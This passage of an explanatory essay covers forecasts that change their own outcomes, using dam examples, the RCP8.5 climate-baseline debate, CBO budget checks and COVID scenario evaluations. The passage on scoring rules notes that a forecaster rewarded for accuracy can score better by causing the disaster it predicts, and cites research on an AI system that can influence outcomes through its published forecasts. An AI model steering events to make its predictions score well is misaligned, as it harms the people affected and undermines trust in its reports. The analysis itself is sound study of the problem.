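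In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) reached a less hopeful result for an economy with many traders and an uncertain future. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Philosophers have also disputed Simon's argument, for instance in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982). One difficulty is that voters come in whole numbers, so an election result cannot change perfectly smoothly, though in a large electorate the jumps are too small to matter much.

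A self-consistent forecast isn't necessarily the best one to publish. The town is safer if the engineers publish 50% than if they publish 36%, and publishing 100% would cut the risk to 10%. But if people found out that the engineers had exaggerated and became half as responsive to the next warning, even a forecast of 100% would leave the risk at 30%.

### When the response jumps

Governments often act only when a figure reaches a threshold. Suppose a dam has a 50% risk of failure, and a council will repair it, cutting the risk to 10%, only if engineers publish a risk of 40% or more. No figure the engineers could publish would be correct, because any figure below 40% leaves the true risk at 50%, and any figure of 40% or more reduces it to 10%.

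Uncertainty about the council can restore a self-consistent figure. Suppose the engineers don't know the threshold, and think the chance of a repair rises evenly from zero if they publish 30% to certainty if they publish 50%. They can then publish 36.7%, because that figure gives a one in three chance of a repair and the average risk is ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 10%, or 36.7%. But the figure is correct only as an average, because the dam will have a risk of either 50% or 10%.

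The self-consistent forecast is also fragile, and the engineers would never find it by trial and error. In this range, each extra percentage point in the published figure lowers the average risk by two. If they publish 38%, the average risk is 34%, and if they then publish 34%, it is 42%. Each revision takes them further from the self-consistent figure, until the forecast alternates between 10% and 50%.

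*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, however much the predictions influence people. This accuracy is statistical, meaning that a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at the predicted probabilities.

Forecasts can be right on average even with a sharp threshold, if there are many of them. Suppose a thousand towns have the same dam and the same council rule. The engineers publish a figure just under 40% for three-quarters of the towns, chosen at random, and 40% for the rest. The first group has a risk of 50% and the second a risk of 10%, so about 40% of all the dams fail. The published figures are right on average, but each is badly wrong for the town that receives it, so this accuracy doesn't help the residents of any single town.

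### When people wait for one another

In the dam example, a higher published risk always leads to more action. Palacio-Vera calls people who behave roughly like this "hermits", because they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. They help if they think a shared resource is in danger and leave the work to others if they think it is safe. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do. His examples are traffic jams for hermits, since drivers try to avoid roads they expect to be full, and bank runs for trackers, since depositors withdraw their money if they think others will.

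Suppose three towns share the dam, and each will pay for repairs only if it expects the other two to pay. The risk is 10% with the repairs and 50% without them. If the engineers publish 50% and explain that no town will pay, none of them pays, and the forecast is correct. If they publish 10% and everyone believes them, all three towns pay, and that forecast is correct too. Both forecasts are self-consistent, so the engineers cannot choose between them on accuracy alone.

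Palacio-Vera finds that, for groups made up of trackers, a fully believed public prediction can be correct even when nobody could have made a correct private one. The main obstacle is credibility. If one town doubts the predicted 10%, it keeps its money, which gives the others a reason to keep theirs.

Workers who expect high inflation ask for larger pay rises, and firms then raise prices to cover them. A forecast of high inflation could therefore cause some of the inflation it predicts, while a believable forecast that inflation will return to 2% can help bring it down. In May 2026 Catherine Mann, a Bank of England policymaker, worried that high inflation late in the year could be built into wage deals for 2027, investingLive reported.

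Paying forecasters for accuracy would not reliably make them choose the better outcome. A common scoring method penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a correct forecast has probability *p*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% one. Here the forecaster would prefer the 10% forecast, which gets the dam repaired. But if an unrepaired dam were 99% certain to fail, the penalty for predicting disaster would be only about 0.01, and the forecaster would score better by causing the disaster. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a related problem for an AI system that is scored on its forecasts and can influence the outcome by publishing them.

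### When readers relax because they expect a response

A low figure that assumes a strong response can make that response less likely, as with epidemic projections. If the engineers in the original example publish 10% because they expect the council to act, the town does little and the true risk is 46%.

A self-consistent forecast accounts for how its readers will react to it. The 36% already reflects that the town does less after reading 36% than it would after reading 50%. An ordinary expected-response forecast may not account for this, because the forecaster may have predicted what the council would do without considering how it would react to the forecast. The forecaster may also have overlooked how outside readers would react. The government of an oil-importing country might see the low demand in the IEA's Additional Response Case as a reason to leave reducing demand to other countries,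 and readers of an AI risk estimate that includes future safety measures might do less to bring those measures about.

A central bank can misread its own forecast if it overlooks the interest rates the forecast assumes. Between July and November 2026, the market path for the Bank of England's rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points on average for 2027 to 2029, partly because of the economic news. In the central projection, those higher expected rates and falling energy prices help bring inflation down to 1.8% by the end of 2029. Inflation would be higher without the expected rate rises, so the 1.8% doesn't show that the bank could skip them.

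The bank's rule-based runs are a partial safeguard because they recalculate inflation whenever they change the interest rate. In the later years, they support somewhat lower rates than investors expect, though still high enough to restrain the economy.

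## When a no-action baseline overstates the danger, and by how much

A no-action baseline is too high as a forecast when people are likely to respond and their response would reduce the harm. Let R be the risk if nobody responds, p the probability of a response, and e the share of the risk that the response removes. With probability p the risk falls to R(1 − e), and otherwise it stays at R. The expected risk is therefore

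pR(1 − e) + (1 − p)R = R(1 − pe),

and the no-action figure is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − pe).

Suppose a dam has a 20% chance of failing if nobody responds. The council has a 70% chance of repairing it, which would cut the risk by 60%, to 8%. The expected risk is therefore 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 20%, or 11.6%. The no-action figure is about 1.7 times the expected risk.

The table gives the factor for other values of p and e.

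| Probability of a response | Removes 30% of the risk | Removes 60% | Removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

R cancels out, so the factor is the same for a 2% risk as for a 20% risk. Most of the errors in the table are modest. The no-action figure is at least double the expected risk only if pe is at least 0.5, which requires the response to have at least an even chance of happening and to remove at least half the risk. Above that level the factor rises quickly, and small disagreements start to matter. If two people agree that a response would remove 90% of the risk, but one thinks it 70% likely and the other 90%, the first expects about twice as much remaining risk as the second.

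If several responses are possible but only one can happen, their products pe add up, where p is the probability of a response and e is the share of the risk it removes. For the weakening dam at the start, the risk was 32.3% if the grouting contract lapsed. Renewal was 50% likely and would remove 70% of that risk, and the wall was 30% likely and would remove 86%. The products sum to 0.61, so the no-action baseline overstates the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6, the same as dividing 32.3% by the forecast of 12.6%.

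The value of e has to be the average effect in the cases where people respond. A forecaster can easily make the mistake of taking p from late responses and e from early ones. If the council is 70% likely to act, but only after a visible crack has appeared, when repairs can remove just 20% of the risk, the factor is 1.16 instead of 1.7.

A no-action figure misleads a reader only if a response is likely, the response would work, and the reader takes the figure for a forecast. The 20% doesn't mislead a councillor voting on the repairs, because the choice is between 20% and 8%.

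### Responses that add to the danger

If a response raises the risk, e is negative and the no-action figure is too low. For example, a company might read that a rival will soon build a dangerous AI system, and skip its own safety tests to get there first. If the no-action risk is 20%, and such a race is 70% likely and would raise the risk by half, to 30%, the expected risk is 27%.

False security can have the same effect. Suppose a new wall cuts the chance of a flood by 60%, but people feel safe behind it and build until there are three times as many homes in the water's path. Expected damage is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times what it was. The value of e is 0.6 for the chance of a flood but −0.2 for the damage, so an author has to decide which harm the figure describes before estimating the effect of a response.

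A warning can prompt a useful response or a race that makes the danger worse. Suppose the no-action risk is 20%, with a 50% chance of a response that removes 60% of it and a 30% chance of a race that increases it by half. The expected risk is then 17%. Counting only the useful response would give 14%. Responses that make a problem worse aren't rare. The current-law path in CBO's 2012 outlook left out habits of lawmakers that would have increased the debt.

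A baseline can also be too low because it counts measures that may lapse. The dam's ten-year risk was 9.6% with a renewed grouting contract and 32.3% without one. If there is a 20% chance that the council lets the contract run out, the expected risk is 0.8 × 9.6 + 0.2 × 32.3, or 14.1%, so the 9.6% baseline is about a third too low.

This happened on a small scale with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which estimates each year how much the world will warm if countries keep their climate pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put this at 2.3 to 2.5 °C by the end of the century, and warned that the United States' coming withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1 °C. A year later, UNEP replaced the American pledge with the country's current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The gap between countries'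 pledges and what their policies would achieve then appeared to narrow, though governments had done little to strengthen those policies.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-documented argument over a no-action baseline is about the climate scenario RCP8.5. The 8.5 is its radiative forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre, meaning the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap compared with pre-industrial times. In this scenario there is no climate policy and the world burns very large amounts of fossil fuel. Climate modellers used RCP8.5 as their hottest standard case in one round of coordinated model runs, then replaced it in the next round with SSP5-8.5, which has about the same forcing.

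Sarofim, Smith and colleagues explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) that researchers developed RCP8.5 to represent the top tenth of the scenarios available in 2007. That didn't give it a 10% chance of happening, because the scenarios weren't designed to be equally likely. According to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, the researchers also had many lower baselines that were just as plausible without any climate policy. Emissions in these baselines could be as low as in RCP4.5, a much milder scenario, depending on the model and its assumptions about population and growth.

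But the team that built the scenario is partly to blame for the label. In 2011 it described RCP8.5 as "a relatively conservative business as usual case", a passage that *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020) quotes. Other researchers adopted the phrase and gave it different meanings. *Weathering Adaptation* (2019), on planning California's power grid, uses "business as usual" to mean that emissions keep rising at current rates for the rest of the century. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, on South Korea, uses it to mean that current emissions continue.

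That second description is far from accurate. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and in SSP5-8.5 it emits 126 billion tonnes in 2100. The South Korean study also uses the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as a guide to what climate policy would achieve. If emissions would have stayed well below RCP8.5 without any policy, this comparison overstates the effect of policy.

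In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. According to Scientific American, one of their concerns was that presenting it this way could make the Paris targets look less achievable than they are. An exaggerated baseline can therefore discourage people as well as alarm them.

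The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). He described the comment as similar to an earlier piece by Hausfather, which had argued that business as usual would probably lead to only about 3 °C of warming instead of the usually cited 3 to 5 °C. A response on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, accepted dropping the phrase "business as usual" but called the change "not very substantive".

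### The defence of RCP8.5

In August 2020, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy gave a fuller reply in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defending RCP8.5 as a tool for measuring physical climate risk, especially over the next few decades. They reported in the abstract that the scenario's total emissions were within 1% of the historical total, and that it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. In a passage quoted by Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, they argued that most decisions depend on these shorter periods and that the distant future is unknowable anyway.

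A new climate policy takes years to change power stations and cars, and warming depends on all the emissions so far. Over twenty years, e in the formula is therefore small whatever governments do, and a no-action scenario overstates the expected warming only slightly. Someone designing a bridge to last until 2045 makes a smaller error by using RCP8.5 than someone estimating the climate of 2100.

The match with past emissions is weaker evidence, because paths that are close together for fifteen years can end up far apart. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to UNEP. If two paths start at the same level in 2005 and grow at those two rates, their totals after fifteen years differ by less than 7%, but by 2100 the faster path has 2.3 times the yearly emissions of the slower one. A match within 1% rules out some paths, but it doesn't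 show whether the growth will last another eighty years. The same test also gives a different result for the newer scenarios, where two middle cases, SSP4-6.0 and SSP2-4.5, match near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 does.

Probability estimates suggest that RCP8.5 is a poor forecast for 2100. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) finds that the emissions of SSP5-8.5 can be interpreted as a tail risk (an unlikely extreme), even for a baseline. How extreme they are depends on the model and its starting assumptions. But under the same baseline, there is less than a 1% chance that emissions will be low enough to give the world even odds of staying below 2 °C.

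Sarofim and colleagues took 10,000 possible emissions paths, based on experts' judgements about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output, and ran each through a simple climate model with about 1,000 settings. Forcing in 2100 exceeded 8.5 W/m² in about 0.5% of the ten million runs. Median forcing was 5.1 W/m², with 2.8 °C of warming, and 90% of the runs gave between 1.7 and 4.2 °C. Because the experts were estimating what would happen to emissions, their paths probably include much of the policy they expect. That makes the result closer to an expected-response forecast than to a no-action baseline.

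Only 0.03% of the emissions paths exceeded the yearly emissions of SSP5-8.5 in 2100. The chance of exceeding a forcing of 8.5 W/m² is over ten times higher because forests and oceans may absorb less carbon than expected, and methane may also behave differently. Climate policy can lower emissions without changing how the planet reacts to them, so an estimate of e that covers only emissions will probably overstate how much the response reduces the risk.

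Sarofim and colleagues still want modellers to keep a very high case. Researchers who estimate the damage done by each degree of warming need results from a hot world, since some methods can't extrapolate beyond the hottest scenario modelled. Most model runs also stop in 2100, but the chance of exceeding 8.5 rises to about 7% by 2150 and 20% by 2300. Policymakers may also care about unlikely disasters. For general use, Sarofim and colleagues suggest a high case with about a 1% chance of being exceeded, though they accept that others could choose a different threshold.

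The planners of CMIP7, the next round of climate models, intended to lower the high case. Sarofim and colleagues quote the planners' workshop report, which proposed a high case "likely below SSP5-8.5" and "possibly near 7" watts per square metre. Sarofim's team estimates that forcing has about a 7% chance of exceeding 7 watts per square metre in 2100. A scenario at that level would still be a high case, but far less extreme than earlier ones.

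Some studies add a second no-action assumption to the scenario. *Distribution of economic damages due to climate-driven sea-level rise across European regions* combines SSP5-8.5 with the assumption that governments build no new coastal protection after 2015, and states that the combination is not a prediction. If each assumption overstated expected damage by a factor of 1.7, and the two effects multiplied, the damage estimate would be about three times too high.

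### Warming under current policies and pledges

UNEP's recent reports give the following estimates of warming by 2100.

| Year of the report | Current policies continue | Countries meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6 to 2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3 to 2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

If countries also met their net-zero targets, the 2026 figure would be about 2.1 °C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, says in The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns* that the outlook was worse than in 2025 because the United States had formally left the Paris Agreement and researchers had revised their estimates of past emissions upwards. The new pledges other countries had submitted since the previous report hardly made a difference, according to dpa-AFX's *Global Warming Will Breach 1.5°C, Requiring Deep, Fast Cuts, UN Reports*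 (2026).

Estimates of warming under current policies vary by source. Argus Media reports 2.6 °C from another UNEP report, on how far the world will overshoot 1.5 °C. Climate Action Tracker gives 2.7 °C, and the IEA gives about 2.9 °C for its Current Policies Scenario. This range of about 0.3 °C is larger than the 0.2 °C difference that UNEP expects the pledges to make.

All of these estimates are well below RCP8.5. A summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative gives 3.3 to 5.4 °C of warming by 2100 for a world close to that scenario. The middle of the range is about 4.4 °C, or 1.6 times UNEP's figure for current policies. But about 1.4 °C of that warming has already happened, and no response can now prevent it. Counting only the warming still to come, RCP8.5 gives 3.0 °C and current policies give 1.4 °C, a factor of about 2.1. An author can therefore make the overstatement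 look smaller or larger by including or leaving out the harm that has already happened.

The current-policies estimate may itself be too high, since it leaves out the pledges. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that countries meet every pledge and net-zero target, and that otherwise they continue as they are. That reader would expect 2.8 − 0.3 × 0.7, or about 2.6 °C, so the baseline overstates the warming by only 8%. Even if countries were certain to keep every promise, it would overstate the warming by a factor of only 1.3, because it already includes much of the response.

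A projection could also understate the danger if governments weaken their policies or the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Interia's article on the 2026 report, *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), puts the risk of warming above 3.4 °C at 10%.

### Policy, technology or a high starting point

Projected warming is about 1.6 °C lower under current policies than under RCP8.5, but only part of that difference is the effect of the response. Some of it is an initial overestimate, because RCP8.5 was designed as a high case instead of a typical one. The rest comes from climate policy, from technology that became cheap faster than modellers expected, and from the two together.

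The size of the overestimate depends on what would have happened without any policy. If the typical no-policy world would have warmed by 3.6 °C, the overestimate accounts for half of the 1.6 °C. If emissions would have been as low as in RCP4.5, for which the South Korean study gives 2.8 °C, it accounts for nearly all of it. RCP4.5 is at the bottom of the range of baselines, so the true share is probably smaller. It is very unlikely to be zero, though, because RCP8.5 started near the 90th percentile.

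There is strong evidence that technology and policy have reduced expected warming, but only weak evidence of how much. UNEP's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), credits three developments since the 2015 Paris Agreement: solar and wind power outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, fossil fuels grew more slowly than predicted, and climate policies had real effects on emissions. Interia reports that clean power capacity grew three times as fast as forecast, and solar power seven times. UNEP doesn't estimate how many degrees of warming these developments avoided, and the effects of policy and technology may be as hard to separate here as in the IEA's scenarios.

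UNEP did break down one small part of the fall, the 0.3 °C drop in its estimates between the 2024 and 2025 reports. A change in method accounted for 0.1 °C, and Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes the other 0.2 °C to updated national plans and new measures to carry them out. In the pledge-based estimate, the American withdrawal was expected to cancel another 0.1 °C, leaving only 0.1 °C of lasting improvement. That improvement had disappeared by the 2026 report, which put the figure back at 2.6 °C.

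If the published no-action figure is k times the true no-response risk, it overstates the expected risk by a factor of k/(1 − pe). In the dam example, where pe is 0.42, if the engineers had also overestimated the no-response risk by 30%, the published figure would be about 2.2 times the expected risk. Somebody who attributed the whole gap to the council's response would credit it with a 55% cut in risk instead of 42%.

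### Do readers take the figures for forecasts?

The evidence on whether readers treat projections as forecasts is thin and consists mostly of examples. Keyfitz saw users do this with population projections, and newspapers did it with the IEA's Current Policies Scenario in 2025. Some specialists did it with RCP8.5. Skeptical Science blames the mislabelling of RCP8.5 partly on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

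The reply by Schwalm and colleagues also lost its conditions when it was summarized. They had argued that RCP8.5 was useful up to mid-century and that its emissions in 2100 were still plausible. *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*, a summary of their paper by the cryosphere group ICCI, describes the world as "on track" for RCP8.5 and then gives warming of 3.3 to 5.4 °C by 2100. It does mention that emissions will probably be between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 from 2030 to 2050, and that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could make up the difference. But a reader who stops at the headline gets an end-of-century forecast based largely on a match with fifteen years of past emissions.

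These cases show that even experts sometimes drop the condition from a conditional figure, but not how often this happens, whether a clearer label would prevent it, or whether it changed any reader's decision. People who collect such mistakes have no reason to record the readers who understood the figure. An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could give some people the 20% figure for the dam on its own, give others the same figure with the words "if nobody repairs it", and ask both groups how likely they think a flood is.

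## How to check a projection whose assumptions did not hold

Even readers who notice the words "if nobody repairs it" will eventually want to know whether the figure was sound, which is hard to tell if somebody repaired the dam.

Suppose one engineer estimates that a dam has a 50% chance of failing without repairs, and another estimates 5%. Both think repairs would cut the chance to 1%. The council repairs the dam and it survives. Both engineers gave a repaired dam a 99% chance of surviving, so its survival doesn't show which of them was right about the risk without repairs. If the council had done nothing and the dam had survived, the evidence would have favoured the 5% estimate by 95 to 50, or nearly two to one.

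The alarmed engineer may still say that the dam survived because of the warning. That combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the dam was dangerous, that the repairs made it safe, and that the council made the repairs because of the warning. CDC's Ebola warning, for example, came too late to have started the decline in Liberia.

Counting the harm averted can even reward exaggeration. If a modeller projects 500,000 deaths and 50,000 people die, the modeller can claim 450,000 lives saved. With a projection of a million, the modeller could have claimed 950,000. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of two influential Imperial College simulations, examines the assumptions behind a study that included such a count for 11 European countries.

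Comparing a conditional projection directly with events can also make it look too low. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports that 45,130 people had died of COVID-19 in England by 1 June 2020. That is far below the 510,000 deaths that Report 9 projected for Great Britain without a response, but above 39,000, the most it projected over two years with all four suppression measures and the same R0. A critic could use the same death toll to accuse the Imperial team of exaggerating the danger or of understating it, although neither projection described what Britain did.

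Forecasters can check such a projection better by adjusting it for what people did, rerunning the model with the actual inputs, or publishing several scenarios and scoring the ones closest to what happened.

### Adjusting for later decisions

CBO checks its budget projections after each fiscal year. In January, CBO (2026) compared the results for 2025 with its baselines from June 2024 and January 2025. Both baselines generally assumed that laws would stay the same, but Congress passed new ones. CBO therefore adds the estimated effect of each later law to the old baseline, along with the interest on any extra debt, and compares the adjusted figure with the actual result.

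For these adjustments, CBO uses the estimates that it and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation made around the time each law passed. If CBO re-estimated the laws after seeing the year's results, it could explain away almost any miss. Because it keeps the original estimates, mistakes in them count as part of its projection error. For example, changes to student loans under the 2025 tax and spending act saved $23 billion less than CBO had estimated, and CBO includes that shortfall in its spending error.

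The adjusted baselines compare with the actual results as follows.

| | June 2024 baseline | January 2025 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $334 billion too low (6%) | $203 billion too low (4%) |
| Revenue without customs duties | $216 billion too low (4%) | $89 billion too low (2%) |
| Deficit | $214 billion too high | $101 billion too high |
| Deficit without customs duties | $95 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

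An error of 6% is ordinary for CBO, whose comparable revenue projections for 1983 to 2024 missed by about 6% on average and were too high about as often as too low.

The June 2024 baseline projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion because the administration began raising tariffs in February 2025. Those increases account for about half of the revenue error in the January 2025 baseline.

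CBO had not tried to predict the new tariffs, just as it does not try to predict new laws. Under an agreement with the budget committees, it ignores changes in administrative policy until the administration takes clear, official and public action. Yet when CBO measures its errors, it removes the effects of new laws but not those of new tariffs. This is because it already has cost estimates for new laws, which it can add to the baseline, while the effects of unusual executive decisions can be hard to separate from everything else that changes revenue. CBO also leaves the effects of court decisions in its errors, so the revenue lost through the Supreme Court's tariff ruling will presumably count as an error.

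This convention changes the result for the January 2025 baseline, whose projected deficit was too high by the official score but slightly too low once CBO left out customs duties. Leaving them out gives a fairer test of how well CBO forecasts the economy and programme costs, although the correction is rough because tariffs also affect income and corporate taxes. The official score is more useful to someone who relied on the baseline to predict government borrowing.

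Addition works for budgets because the cost of one law usually depends little on the others. In Report 9, the effect of closing schools depended on the other measures in force, so nobody could have given each measure a fixed number of lives saved and subtracted the total from 510,000.

### Rerunning the model with the actual inputs

If responses interact, modellers can rerun the model with what people actually did. This separates mistakes about the inputs from mistakes in the model. As RealClimate (2019) explains, an old climate model with perfect physics would still have projected the wrong temperature if it was run on the assumption that the air would contain 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, as some were.

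Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected and observed warming over time. Ten projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

They then corrected for the inputs. Instead of running the old models again, they divided each model's warming by the increase in radiative forcing it had assumed, and did the same for the real world. They multiplied the result by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

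implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from a 1.5-watt increase in forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6 °C from a 1-watt increase. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both the projected and the actual warming were 0.6 °C per watt, so the error came from the assumed forcing.

After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including five that had failed before. One projection that had passed, published by Mitchell in 1970, now failed. It had projected about the right warming partly because two errors happened to offset each other. Like several other models of that decade, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to extra forcing at once, which gave too much warming per watt. It also left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which gave too little forcing.

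The correction is convincing because it could make a model look worse. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the correction did not raise scores overall.

The best-known case is the set of projections that James Hansen's team published in 1988, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. The middle scenario, which the team thought perhaps the most plausible, projected 54% more warming than occurred. Forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than the central estimate of actual forcing, mainly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 20% too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. Critics who quote the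 54% as an error in the physics are including the effect of the team's assumptions about future emissions.

The method fails for Hansen's lowest scenario, which assumed drastic cuts in emissions and roughly constant forcing after 2000. The oceans take time to warm, so temperature no longer changes in proportion to forcing when forcing suddenly levels off. The scenario failed the corrected test, although Hansen's two higher scenarios, from the same model, passed. A simple ratio therefore works only when the assumed inputs are fairly close to the real ones. If people respond strongly to a danger, the inputs in a no-action baseline will be far from the real ones, and modellers need to rerun the full model.

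The IPCC's sixth assessment report includes a chart, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, that plots some of the same projections both against time and against forcing.

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, came closer to truly rerunning the model behind Report 9. The Imperial team had not modelled the actual lockdown, so none of its published figures could be tested directly. Rice and colleagues used CovidSim, a public version of the code, to simulate school closures, case isolation, household quarantine and general social distancing for three months from late March 2020, and compared the results with recorded deaths.

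The model fitted the deaths well only with an earlier start to the epidemic and an R0 between about 3.0 and 3.5, compared with 2.2 and 2.4 in Report 9's mitigation runs. This suggests that Report 9 did not exaggerate how easily the virus spread. A higher R0 would also have raised its projection of deaths without a response.

This is weaker evidence than the climate study provides, because Rice and colleagues chose the two values after seeing the death figures. They acknowledge that changing other parameters could also have fitted the data. One independent check was less favourable. The best fit had about 10% of the population infected in the first wave, while antibody tests at the time suggested about 5%. The tests may have missed some infections, or the virus may have spread disproportionately among older people, who are more likely to die. The rerun also could not show whether people would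 have carried on as normal without a lockdown.

Modellers can also use a rerun to estimate the harm that a different response would have averted. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* describes a separate model of England that gives 46,393 deaths by 1 June under the actual timing of the measures, close to the 45,130 recorded. With the measures a week earlier, the model gives about 12,000 deaths, some 34,000 fewer. This is better than subtracting actual deaths from an old projection, because the model first has to reproduce what happened. But nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done, and even for the actual timing the model's range was 33,758 to 61,397 deaths.

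### Scoring the scenario closest to events

Modellers can avoid some of this reconstruction by publishing results for several sets of assumptions in advance. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did this from February 2021 to November 2022, releasing 14 of its 16 rounds of projections. The two it did not release were a practice round and one it cancelled when the Omicron variant made that round's assumptions obsolete.

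Most rounds had four scenarios, built from two uncertain factors with two values each. For example, a round could combine high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. Between four and nine teams ran each scenario through their own models and projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. The Hub then combined their results.

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked the assumptions. Across the 14 public rounds, the Hub's scenarios varied an uncertain factor in 28 cases, and the team could check 19 of them against later data. In 14 of those 19, the true value fell between the two values the Hub had chosen for most or all of the period.

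They then picked out what they called plausible scenario-weeks, in two steps:

- They discarded every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
- For each remaining week, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to what happened, or two scenarios if the data could not separate them.

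This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. If a projection missed badly in one of them, the error probably came from the model rather than the scenario.

The combined projections came with ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time, but they contained it only 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. The ranges from individual models typically contained it only 40% to 42% of the time.

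The Hub did much better than a simple model in which numbers stay at their current level. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, although those had newer data for most of the period. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, the Hub's central projection showed an increase only 24% of the time.

This kind of evaluation helped narrow down why projections of the 2021 Delta wave were wrong. The scenarios had a realistic range for how easily the variant spread, but the projections still got the timing and size of the wave wrong, so that assumption could not explain the error. Howerton and colleagues suggest instead that vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people had changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer.

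Choosing the closest scenario did not perfectly isolate the models' errors. If it had, the plausible scenario-weeks should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. This suggests that the combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues say that rerunning the models with the actual values might test them better.

The scenarios also became outdated quickly. An unanticipated variant arrived after 22 weeks on average, and the Hub usually took about five weeks to get from scenario design to publication. In later rounds, the Hub's scenarios allowed for new variants that could evade immunity, and the evaluators treated those scenarios as valid throughout.

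Even a good score doesn't show that the Hub correctly estimated a policy's effect. That estimate is the difference between a scenario with the policy and one without it, and only one of them can happen.

### What forecasters need to write down

Each method needs records from before anyone knew the outcome.

| Method | What to record beforehand |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for later decisions | The policy cut-off date, and an estimate of each new measure's effect when people adopt it |
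| Rerunning the model | The assumed inputs as numbers, and either the code or enough results to show how the output depends on the inputs |
| Scoring the closest scenario | Assumptions that someone can later measure, a range for each result, and a rule for choosing the closest scenario |

A short record can be enough to check a projection. To include an early climate paper, Hausfather and colleagues needed its publication date, its assumed future carbon dioxide concentrations and its projected temperatures for at least two dates. With these, they could check a 1970 paper almost fifty years later without its code. CBO dates its assumptions precisely. For example, its January 2025 projection of customs duties assumes the tariffs in place on January 17.

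The Hub published its scenarios and collected the teams' projections in a public online repository. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* presents shared software that helps new groups run and evaluate projections in a standard way. But the evaluators decided after the event which scenario-weeks were plausible. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the scenarios in the comparison, because ordinary forecasters get only one attempt. A selection rule published beforehand would leave less room for favourable choices, but it would not reduce the scenarios' advantage of having more than one attempt.

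### Where all three methods fail

Projections of one-off events are hard to check even with perfect records. Suppose engineers say that a repaired dam has an 8% chance of failing, and a critic says 2%. If the dam survives, that favours the critic by only 98 to 92. If twenty similar dams all survived, the ratio would be about 3.5 to 1. CBO can judge its latest error against four decades of earlier ones, but someone warning of a single disaster has no such record. The best substitute is to project things that people can observe in the meantime, such as how fast the seepage will grow if the council delays repairs. Accurate seepage projections would support the engineers' understanding of the dam, though they would not directly test the chance of failure.

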